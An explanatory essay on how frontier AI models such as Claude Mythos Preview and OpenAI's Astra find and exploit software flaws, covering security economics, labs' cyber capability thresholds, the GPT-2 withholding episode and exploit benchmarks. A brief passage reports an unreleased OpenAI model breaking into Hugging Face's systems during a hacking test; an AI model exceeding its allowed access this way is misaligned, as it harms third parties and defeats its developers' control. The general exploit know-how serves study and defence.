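# Frontier AI models and the security assumptions of modern society

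## What security assumptions does modern society rest on?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. During 2025 and 2026 they became good at finding mistakes in software and writing programs that exploit those mistakes to break in, work previously done by a small number of specialists. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. That month Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, warned that assumptions behind modern security might no longer hold.

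A security assumption is a condition that must hold for a protective measure to work. A bank can let customers move money by telephone as long as a voice shows who is calling. A hospital can take two weeks to fix a flaw in its servers as long as attackers need longer than that to exploit it. People seldom write such conditions down. Spokoiny's *Cyber resilience was always the goal. Frontier AI makes it urgent* lists three: attackers work at human speed, sophisticated attacks need scarce expertise, and defenders have time to patch, detect and respond. Spokoiny is security chief at Check Point, which sells defences and so profits from alarm, but the list describes how defenders have ordinarily planned.

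### Flaws, exploits and fixes

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that someone could use to make a system do what it should not. OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls, had one for 27 years that let anyone able to connect to a machine crash it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also counts weak procedures as vulnerabilities, so a help desk that resets passwords for any plausible caller has one too.

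An *exploit* is a working method or program for taking advantage of a vulnerability. The exploit for a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was a series of six network requests that gave a stranger full control of the server. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that an input that crashes a program may be useless to an attacker, and that an attack that works on a test machine may fail against a hardened target. Headline counts of "bugs" don't distinguish between crashes, vulnerabilities and working exploits.

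A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, so no fix exists. The OpenBSD flaw was a zero-day until Anthropic reported it. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability, such as the update a phone installs overnight. An *N-day* is a publicly known vulnerability with a patch that many systems have not yet installed. For example, a Linux flaw that developers fixed in 2024 is still an N-day on any server that has not been updated since. N-days can be more dangerous than zero-days because the flaw is public and the patch shows where it is, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). This is the technical report from Anthropic's red team, staff who attack systems to test them.

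*Fuzzing* is automated testing with random inputs. Testers feed FFmpeg, a program that many video services use, millions of randomly generated video files and watch for crashes. Fuzzing has helped remove many flaws, but it misses some. One flaw in FFmpeg survived for 16 years, although automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times. The flaw is triggered only when a single video frame contains 65,536 slices, and frames in real video contain only a handful.

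*Coordinated disclosure* is the custom by which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a patch, and only then publishes. Anthropic followed it with FFmpeg, describing flaws after the maintainers had fixed them. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists five steps: collect the report, analyse it with the vendor, work out a fix, give users time to apply it, and publish. If a vendor does not respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to make contact, even if there is no patch. The custom is a compromise. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, holds that users deserve to know about flaws in what they use, but that telling them before a fix exists exposes them to attack.

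### What everyday services take for granted

Phones, web browsers and online banking depend heavily on expert attackers being scarce and costly. Exploit prices give a rough measure of that scarcity. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome ones, according to press reports that Pesoli and colleagues cite. Attackers have little reason to use something that valuable on an ordinary customer's savings account. Anthropic likewise says the flaws its model found had lasted so long because few people had the skill to find and use them.

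But scarcity has protected less than those prices suggest, because most break-ins need no rare skill. Pesoli and colleagues quote two industry reports from 2025. In Verizon's, 20% of breaches began with vulnerabilities, 22% with abused passwords and other credentials, and 16% with phishing. Mandiant's, based on its own investigations, put exploits at 33%, stolen credentials at 16% and phishing emails at 14%. Even the exploits are often N-days. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* compares the situation to a row of bicycles, many unlocked, where better lock cutters lead to only slightly more theft.

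Nearly every hospital, office and public utility maintains its systems on the assumption that people can install fixes before attackers turn them into exploits. Testing an update before it touches patient records is prudent if attackers are slow, and turning a patch into an exploit has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. Some equipment has never fit this routine. In Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan distinguish phones, browsers and major internet services, which owners can patch easily, from internet-connected cars, electrical transformers and fridges, and from the old systems that banks and airlines still run.

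Much of that second group, including water treatment, power distribution, medical devices and small banks, has relied for protection on running software that few outsiders ever see. Security specialists have long considered obscurity poor protection, a principle that LSU's *Shaking Pandora’s Box* restates. Schneier and David Lie, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), expect Mythos on its own to do worst on this software, because language models perform best on material that resembles their training data. They worry about an attacker who already knows industrial controls or medical devices and uses the model to do more with that knowledge. Keeping source code secret is also a weaker defence than it was, since Carlini and colleagues had Mythos reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs and then search it for flaws.

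Card payments, private messages, remote access to company networks and the digital signatures that phones use to check that updates are genuine all depend on encryption. Encryption depends on *hardness assumptions*, which are unproven beliefs that nobody can solve certain mathematical problems in practical time. The RSA system, for instance, depends on nobody being able to recover two very large prime numbers from their product. If a hardness assumption fails, even correctly written programs that rely on it fail. Coding mistakes in encryption programs are less serious because each can be fixed with a patch. Mythos found several in widely used cryptography libraries, including some that would let an attacker forge certificates or read protected traffic.

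Bank call centres, remote account opening, payroll departments and IT help desks accept a voice, a face or a document as evidence of who someone is. Days after the Mythos announcement, Fortune (2026) reported the argument that attackers can already get into companies by posing as an employee's boss or an IT worker. According to FBI figures reported by SC Media, losses to online fraud were $17.6 billion in 2025. Nearly half of that was investment fraud, but the next-largest categories, business email compromise (posing as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment) and fake technical support, both rely on impersonation. Reported ransomware losses were about $32 million.

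The last assumption is that writing takes enough effort to keep the number of requests manageable, whether they are honest or hostile. Courts, benefits offices, complaint departments and volunteer software projects all depend on this, and software maintainers are already seeing it fail. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) advises companies to plan for ten times as many vulnerability findings and says a spreadsheet and a weekly meeting probably won't be enough to handle them. It adds that open-source maintainers already receive so many poor automated reports that many have begun to ignore anything that looks machine-written, so good reports go unread too.

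### Why weakly protected systems survive

Most of these assumptions are claims about cost. In the traditional model of security, one defender faces one determined attacker who will try everything, so any gap is fatal. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a Microsoft Research article from the mid-2010s, Herley observes that this model cannot describe two billion internet users. Even if there were two million criminals, there would be a thousand users for each of them. If every gap were fatal, everyone would be hacked every day, but most careless people come to no harm.

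Herley's explanation is that criminals need a profit. An attack is worth making only if

chance of success × value of the target > cost of the attack.

In an illustrative case with invented figures, a small firm holds something worth $50,000 to a thief, and an attack has a 20% chance of success. The expected gain is $10,000 before the cost of the attack. If the attack takes $200,000 of expert labour, the thief loses $190,000 on average and leaves the firm alone. If the same attack costs $2,000, the thief gains $8,000 on average. The firm's defences are identical in both cases, and its owner would see no warning of the change.

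An attacker's costs include more than breaking in. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), an earlier paper by Herley and Dinei Florêncio, points out that knowing a dog's name might open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield. Thieves also have to find good victims. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a thief needs one success in twenty attempts to break even, the thief must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among good victims than among the rest. Even with a stolen bank password, a thief still has to get the money out. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need go-betweens to pass the cash on, and in Herley's account the supply of go-betweens limits the trade more than the supply of passwords does.

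The same arithmetic explains why criminals have ignored little-used software. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) expresses the value of an attack as profit per victim times number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals target widely used programs. If exploits become cheaper to develop, smaller programs become worth attacking too.

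Whether AI lowers the other costs is less settled. Carlini and colleagues tested one of them, the labour of working out what a particular victim has worth stealing, using half a million Enron emails. A language model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of its hits were correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly over 300, with just under 70% correct. In 2025 the model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the older tool, though the researchers expected prices to fall. The experiment does not show that AI makes go-betweens easier to recruit. The inequality also applies poorly to spies and saboteurs, for whom a target's value is not a sum of money.

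### Friction and hard barriers

Some defences change the inequality by making an attack more tedious, and others by making it less likely to succeed. Carlini and colleagues call the first kind *friction*. Anthropic's companion guidance gives examples such as extra machines to hop through, limits on how often someone can try a password, services on unusual network ports, and login codes sent by text message. Friction works on human attackers, who get bored or have better uses for their time, but it hinders software much less, because software can run thousands of persistent attempts in parallel. A *hard barrier*, such as a login key that never leaves a physical device or the absence of a network connection, lowers the chance of success however patient the attacker is.

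The two kinds of defense are harder to tell apart than the terms suggest. Placing an operating system's core at a random location in memory keeps an attacker from knowing what to overwrite, and Anthropic's team counts this as a hard barrier. The team's report also describes Mythos getting past it on Linux, by using one flaw to learn the location and another to do the damage. Repetition alone would not have been enough, because the model needed a second vulnerability. A hard barrier of this sort therefore gives less protection the more flaws there are to find.

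### Has security been stable for twenty years?

In a report from Anthropic's red team, Carlini and colleagues write that, after the upheaval of the early internet, the world has spent twenty years in a "relatively stable security equilibrium", in which techniques grew more sophisticated but attacks kept the same shape they had in 2006. The 2025 paper on monetising exploits describes the past decade similarly, but it shares two authors with the red team's report and so offers little independent support.

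Victims of cybercrime may disagree that the situation is stable. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, up from 3,156 the year before, and not every victim files one. CyberScoop reports that health care, manufacturing and financial services were among the sectors hit most. Gangs that once encrypted files and sold back the key now also threaten to publish the files, so good backups are no longer enough to protect a victim. Anthropic's Glasswing announcement puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it calls the figure hard to estimate, and names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of attacks on infrastructure.

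James Lewis, a former official who is sceptical about Mythos, goes further in a 2026 essay for CEPA, a policy institute. Lewis argues that the leading cyber powers have probably had comparable abilities for years, at greater expense, and that they and the best ransomware gangs already succeed so often that a better tool can add little. Lewis says China has already broken into tens of millions of household devices. Lewis gives no figures for the success rate, and the claim about secret abilities is a reasonable guess.

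The equilibrium describes how criminals attacked, but it is misleading about harm, because losses have been heavy throughout. The economics held steady. Criminals went after popular software and easy victims because anything else cost too much, so defenders could predict roughly where the effort would go. Cheaper attacks disturb that pattern, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies made the point about cost in an open letter in August. Lewis does not really disagree. He expects the main beneficiaries to be countries and criminal groups that until now lacked the skill, and predicts a surge in crime as they find flaws faster than defenders can repair them. But he thinks fear of escalation restrains states in peacetime, and that cheaper exploits do not reduce that fear.

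## What did the AI labs foresee, and how did they define the threshold?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) argued, eight years before Mythos, that AI would make attacks cheaper and so widen the range of people worth attacking. The paper followed a workshop in Oxford in 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Two of those then at OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, went on to co-found Anthropic, the company that held back Mythos.

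### What the 2018 report predicted

Brundage and colleagues started from a trade-off between the cost of phishing and its success rate. Mass phishing costs almost nothing per message but seldom works. Spear phishing, which tailors a message to one person, works better but takes skilled labour. If software can research the target and write the message, attackers no longer have to choose between low cost and effectiveness. More people can then afford to attack, each can attack more often, and targets that weren't worth the effort become worth it. This is Herley's inequality with a falling attack cost, and Brundage and colleagues cite Herley for the trade-off.

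They expected AI to learn from past flaws in code how to find new ones and write exploits for them. They also expected criminals to automate tasks such as talking to ransomware victims. They pointed to a company already selling software to imitate individual voices, and saw no obvious reason why these imitations could not become indistinguishable from genuine recordings, unless someone built a way to authenticate the real ones. They thought chatbots might eventually pose as another person on a video call.

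Little of this had happened yet. According to the report, no publicly documented attack was known to have used AI. The best autonomous hacking program had won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but then did poorly against human experts. The report covered technology that looked plausible within five years and presented its scenarios as illustrations, some of which might not prove possible in that time.

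In one of those 2018 scenarios, criminals use neural networks to steer fuzzing tools, find dozens of new exploits, and put them into ransomware called WannaLaugh. It infects hundreds of millions of devices and demands €300 from each victim. Fully updated operating systems and browsers mostly resist it, but older phones and internet-connected gadgets do not. The scenario was wrong in two ways. In 2026, Mythos found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, the software that was safest in the scenario, and it was a general-purpose language model rather than a specialised security tool.

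Brundage and colleagues also suggested that researchers study "central access licensing", in which a developer keeps control of a system and lets approved people use it. AI companies now provide access to their models' strongest hacking abilities in roughly this way.

### GPT-2, the first model withheld

A year later, OpenAI tried holding back a model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*, whose authors included Brundage, Clark and Amodei. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It did not list hacking,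 which nobody expected GPT-2 to be capable of. The model still made basic errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

The announcement was more tentative than its later reputation suggests. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model. It hoped to limit who would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

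Opinion split at once over OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied on social media for the truth more than ever. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay from the teaching organisation fast.ai, made the case for release, which it said had received little careful attention.

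OpenAI then released the model in steps. The first public version had 117 million parameters, the adjustable values set during training. A version with 345 million followed in May, and the full one had 1.5 billion. Outside partners got the larger versions early. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

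The delay did not stop others from replicating the model. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a deeplearning.ai newsletter item, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full version, some of which also staged their releases. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated it in August 2019.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model about nine months after announcing it and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detection software caught about 95% of the model's output, which was not enough to rely on alone. But readers in a Cornell survey rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next smaller model's, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10, so waiting longer had little benefit. OpenAI conceded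 that it could not see every threat, and thought misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable.

The feared flood of machine-written deception did not come in 2019, though the evidence for that is limited to nine months of looking by a company and its partners. The episode gives firmer evidence that withholding a model gains only months once others know that such a model is possible and can afford to train one.

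### How OpenAI defined a dangerous level of hacking ability

OpenAI made a one-off judgement about GPT-2, without a written standard. It adopted a standard in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which describes how the company will track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from its models. Such policies depend on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each risk OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

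OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model can do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI says it is concerned that automation at this level could multiply the volume of existing kinds of attack and upset the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack relative to those needed to defend. A model that could run an ordinary break-in from start to finish against a few hundred competently managed companies would clearly qualify.

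The Critical threshold covers new kinds of attack as well as more attacks. A model meets it if, with tools but no human help, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also meets it if, given only a broad goal such as breaking into a particular bank's systems, it can devise and carry out a new way to do it.

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must protect its files against theft, have safeguards against misuse before release, and have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

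*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong soon after the 2025 revision, called the High definition vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It objected to the word "automating" in the High definition, because AI might greatly strengthen human hackers well before it replaced them. It also played down the danger of hacking through a model that stays on the developer's computers, since small misuse would probably be noticed before large misuse and the developer could then withdraw the model.

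OpenAI had meanwhile stopped tracking persuasion, which had its own thresholds in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The company argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and noted that the old Critical level had described content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to action. The removal matters for any safeguard that relies on people such as help desk or payroll staff to make sound judgements.

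### Google DeepMind's version, and a gap in Anthropic's

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took the opposite course on persuasion. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation", meaning models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The company's policy had covered cybersecurity from the start. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it among the areas covered in May 2024.

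Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone prepare or carry out a cyberattack, and sets each level at the least ability a model would need to do so. It also sets an *alert threshold*, meant to give it time to respond before a model reaches the level. Once a model reaches a level, the company must make a *safety case*, a detailed argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable, before releasing the model to outsiders.

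This is looser than it sounds. The safeguards against misuse are a condition only for outside release, not for internal use or further development. Google DeepMind may also consider what other public models can already do when it judges whether a release is acceptable. If a rival has released an equally capable model with few protections, the company can reason that its own adds little risk. That is sensible because an attacker could use the rival's model instead, but it also means that the first careless release lowers the standard for later ones.

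The 2026 revision added lower "tracked" levels to catch lesser dangers sooner, but none for cyber. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but called the governance section thin and objected that the company still relied on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The third version, adopted in February 2026, had no formal cyber threshold when the company withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, goes through the dangers that the policy covers: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that sabotage work they have access to, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It reports hacking ability in a separate section. According to a footnote, the decision against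 general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Anthropic therefore issued the best-known warning about AI and security at its own discretion. It even concluded in the same document that the kinds of catastrophic risk its policy covered remained low. This arguably reflects well on the company, which held back a valuable product when none of its own rules required it. But because no rule applied, outsiders had no standard in the policy for checking the decision or telling when the product should stop being held back.

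| Policy and level | Cyber definition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Protects the model's files, and adds safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Builds zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new attacks from a broad goal | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
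| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Has the least ability needed to open a foreseeable path to severe harm through cyberattack | Makes a safety case before outside release and secures the model's files |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3) | None | No duty specific to cyber |

The companies also set a very high bar for severe harm. OpenAI defines it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To comply with regulations, Anthropic uses a definition that starts at more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. A ransomware campaign that cost hospitals $5 billion would meet that definition but fall far short of OpenAI's. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with Californian and European law, and it overlaps with the company's voluntary policy. None of the three companies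 has a threshold for forging a voice or a face, although that was among the clearest predictions of 2018.

### When the labs said they had reached it

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe cybersecurity risks. That changed within the year. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker breaks into a test system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% in August to 76% in November. That same November, Anthropic wrote that cybersecurity had reached an inflection point, with models now useful to both attackers and defenders.

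In December, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would plan as though every new model could reach High. It also slightly reworded the definition to include models that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites, which partly answers the objection that the original wording required full automation. Axios noted in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that OpenAI had issued a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025, then released a model that did rate High in July. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

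Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability.

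OpenAI responded to both events by slowing down. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold. Experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combine them into working attacks. Two days later OpenAI released Astra to the public with a *Safety overview* (2026), and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

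The release came 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on how one reads the promise. The company stopped some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its large run once it had put new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The promise required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides when it has done so.

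OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. The timing invites suspicion, because the strictest rule first applied that same month. OpenAI's explanation is that danger now arises while it trains and tests a model as well as after release. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since the model involved had not been released. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

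### Are the warnings advertising?

Many people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their models. A New Statesman article published the week after the Mythos announcement mocked the companies for selling their products as demons on the verge of escape, and traced the technique to OpenAI and GPT-2. OpenAI had said that model was dangerous and then released it anyway. In ProMarket, the University of Chicago's competition policy magazine, Madhavi Singh called this a history of "crying wolf" and reported critics' view that the alarm over Mythos was a marketing gimmick that used security as a pretext for keeping the model closed.

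AI companies have a commercial motive for issuing these warnings. Warning that a model can break into almost anything implies that it is the best model available, and frightened companies buy protection. OpenAI's December 2025 warning that High models were coming also publicised a private trial of Aardvark, its agent for finding and fixing software flaws. The AI companies write the definitions, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. No government agency made any of the threshold decisions described above.

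Singh's own concern is competition. Anthropic gave Mythos to a chosen group of companies through Project Glasswing. Google could therefore check its browser for flaws while smaller rivals could not check theirs, and the security company CrowdStrike got an advantage over competitors outside the group. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not in the group, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had chosen its members. Singh argues that such an arrangement could break US antitrust law, which forbids companies to agree to shut others out.

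The timing weighs against the charge that AI labs invented the danger to get attention. The 2018 paper was written mostly by people outside industry, when OpenAI had nothing on sale. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, long before any model came near its upper thresholds. In April 2025 it stated in the same policy that its models were not yet dangerous in this field, which would be odd if it were using fear as advertising. When the thresholds applied, they also slowed OpenAI's schedule and required more computing, which makes publicity an unlikely motive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

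GPT-2 is a weaker precedent for Mythos than it looks. OpenAI was worried about persuasive text, acknowledged its doubts, and had no measurements of harm. The claim about Mythos was that it could find specific flaws in specific programs, which the makers of those programs could confirm or deny. The New Statesman article itself reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos and found it was the first model to finish a simulated attack that would take an experienced human about 20 hours, though the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

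This defence is strongest for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic had not written a cyber threshold years in advance, so its case depends on what others found when they tested the model. An accurate warning also does not resolve the complaint about favoured partners. If Mythos is as capable as Anthropic reported, early access gives those partners a greater advantage over everyone left out.

Singh accepts that the security risks are real and proposes that the US Justice Department review the restrictions. The department can assess a planned collaboration between companies and give its opinion in advance, as it did quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials could ask whether the danger justifies restricting the model as tightly as Anthropic has, and for how long.

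## How well can frontier models find and use software flaws?

Whether Anthropic restricted Mythos too tightly depends partly on how much of an expert attacker's work the model can do. That work includes finding flaws in software and building exploits that use them. AI models became good at finding flaws first, so for a while expert attackers were still almost as scarce as before.

### Why exploits were the bottleneck

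Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a *proof of concept*, an input that demonstrates a flaw, shows only that an attacker can reach the flaw. Attackers usually want an exploit to give them *arbitrary code execution*, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine.

Operating systems and browsers have several defences, and getting past them often takes two or more flaws used together, as with Linux's randomised memory. Browsers also run each web page's code in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off area, so an attacker who takes over the page needs another flaw to get out. An attacker may also get only one try before the victim notices, so an exploit that works one time in five is far less useful than one that works every time.

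Finding flaws was easier to automate than exploiting them, because fuzzing tools had done part of the job for years, a crash is good evidence that a flaw is real, and many copies of a program can search at once. Before Mythos, Anthropic used its Claude Opus 4.6 model to find 112 bugs in Firefox, all of them genuine. But when Carlini and colleagues had the same model write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. An attacker with Opus 4.6 could have found flaws easily but would still have needed a specialist to exploit most of them.

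### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts. These figures count successful attempts, several of which may use the same flaw. The test program imitated the part of Firefox that handles a web page, but it left out the sandbox and the browser's other layers of defence, which a real attacker would also have to get through. The earlier model faced the same reduced target, though, so the increase from 2 to 181 exploits shows how much better Mythos Preview was at this stage of an attack.

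The researchers also ran their models on about a thousand open-source projects, starting once from each of roughly 7,000 points in the code. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale, from an ordinary crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 crashes, nearly all on the lowest two steps, and reached the third step once. Mythos caused 595 crashes on the lowest two steps and a handful on the next two, and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Ten successes from 7,000 starting points is a low rate, but it can be enough for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

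The search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the total is the better measure of the cost. Comparing it with the millions that brokers offer for iPhone exploits would be unfair, because the OpenBSD flaw, the most serious one the search found, lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it.

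A long list of flaws is of little use unless someone can tell which ones matter, and that has also taken expert judgment. Anthropic hired security professionals to check the model's reports before sending them to software makers. Across 198 reports, the reviewers' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. If the reviewers saw the model's rating before choosing their own, the agreement is probably somewhat inflated.

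The most direct evidence on scarcity is anecdotal. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on a remote machine, and by morning it had produced a complete, working exploit. Mythos also exploited the FreeBSD flaw without human guidance, whereas an independent company had shown that Opus 4.6 could do so with a person guiding it. However, that flaw was unusually easy to exploit because the protections that would normally have blocked the attack did not cover that part of the code.

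Mythos sometimes failed where the protections did apply. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including some that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of those into a remote attack. Its only successful kernel attacks started from an ordinary user account on the machine. Nearly a dozen of these combined two to four flaws to gain full control. Mythos also found a flaw in the software that cloud companies use to keep customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build an exploit for it.

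Outsiders could check little of this in April. Anthropic withheld most details because software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will later let anyone confirm that it had those documents at the time, but the fingerprints alone don't show whether the documents contain what Anthropic claims. The researchers still had a good reason to focus on unknown flaws, because a model may simply remember the answer for known ones. In a few Linux tests, Mythos did refer to published exploit walkthroughs.

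### Better-controlled comparisons

In May, two new benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, made it easier to compare models. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. The model receives the flaw and its fix, so the benchmark measures only how well it builds exploits. A program checks for 16 abilities, up to arbitrary code execution, with V8's sandbox on.

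Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, and the benchmark's creators verified the results. Mythos achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so in the standard set-up. Just one other model succeeded, on two flaws, when working inside specially built software. For one flaw, Mythos produced an almost perfectly reliable exploit using a method that Lee and another expert had once discussed and dismissed as too complex.

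ExploitGym, which researchers at Berkeley and other universities developed with help from AI companies, is broader, with 898 patched flaws, and in one respect easier, because its basic form switches off the main defences. It has a two-hour limit. Mythos built a working exploit from the intended flaw in 157 cases, against 15 for Opus 4.6. Including exploits that used a different flaw, the totals are 226 and 36. The benchmark's creators privately estimated that only 60% to 70% of the 898 flaws can lead to code execution. By that estimate, Mythos exploited roughly a quarter of the feasible ones.

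Mythos has a smaller lead on Anthropic's own benchmark of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. On 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026, it took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model. Earlier models were already good at exploiting this kind of contract.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, scoring in April roughly what the trend would have predicted for November. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

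The index also helps explain why some people saw no difference between the two models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which left little room for a difference to show.

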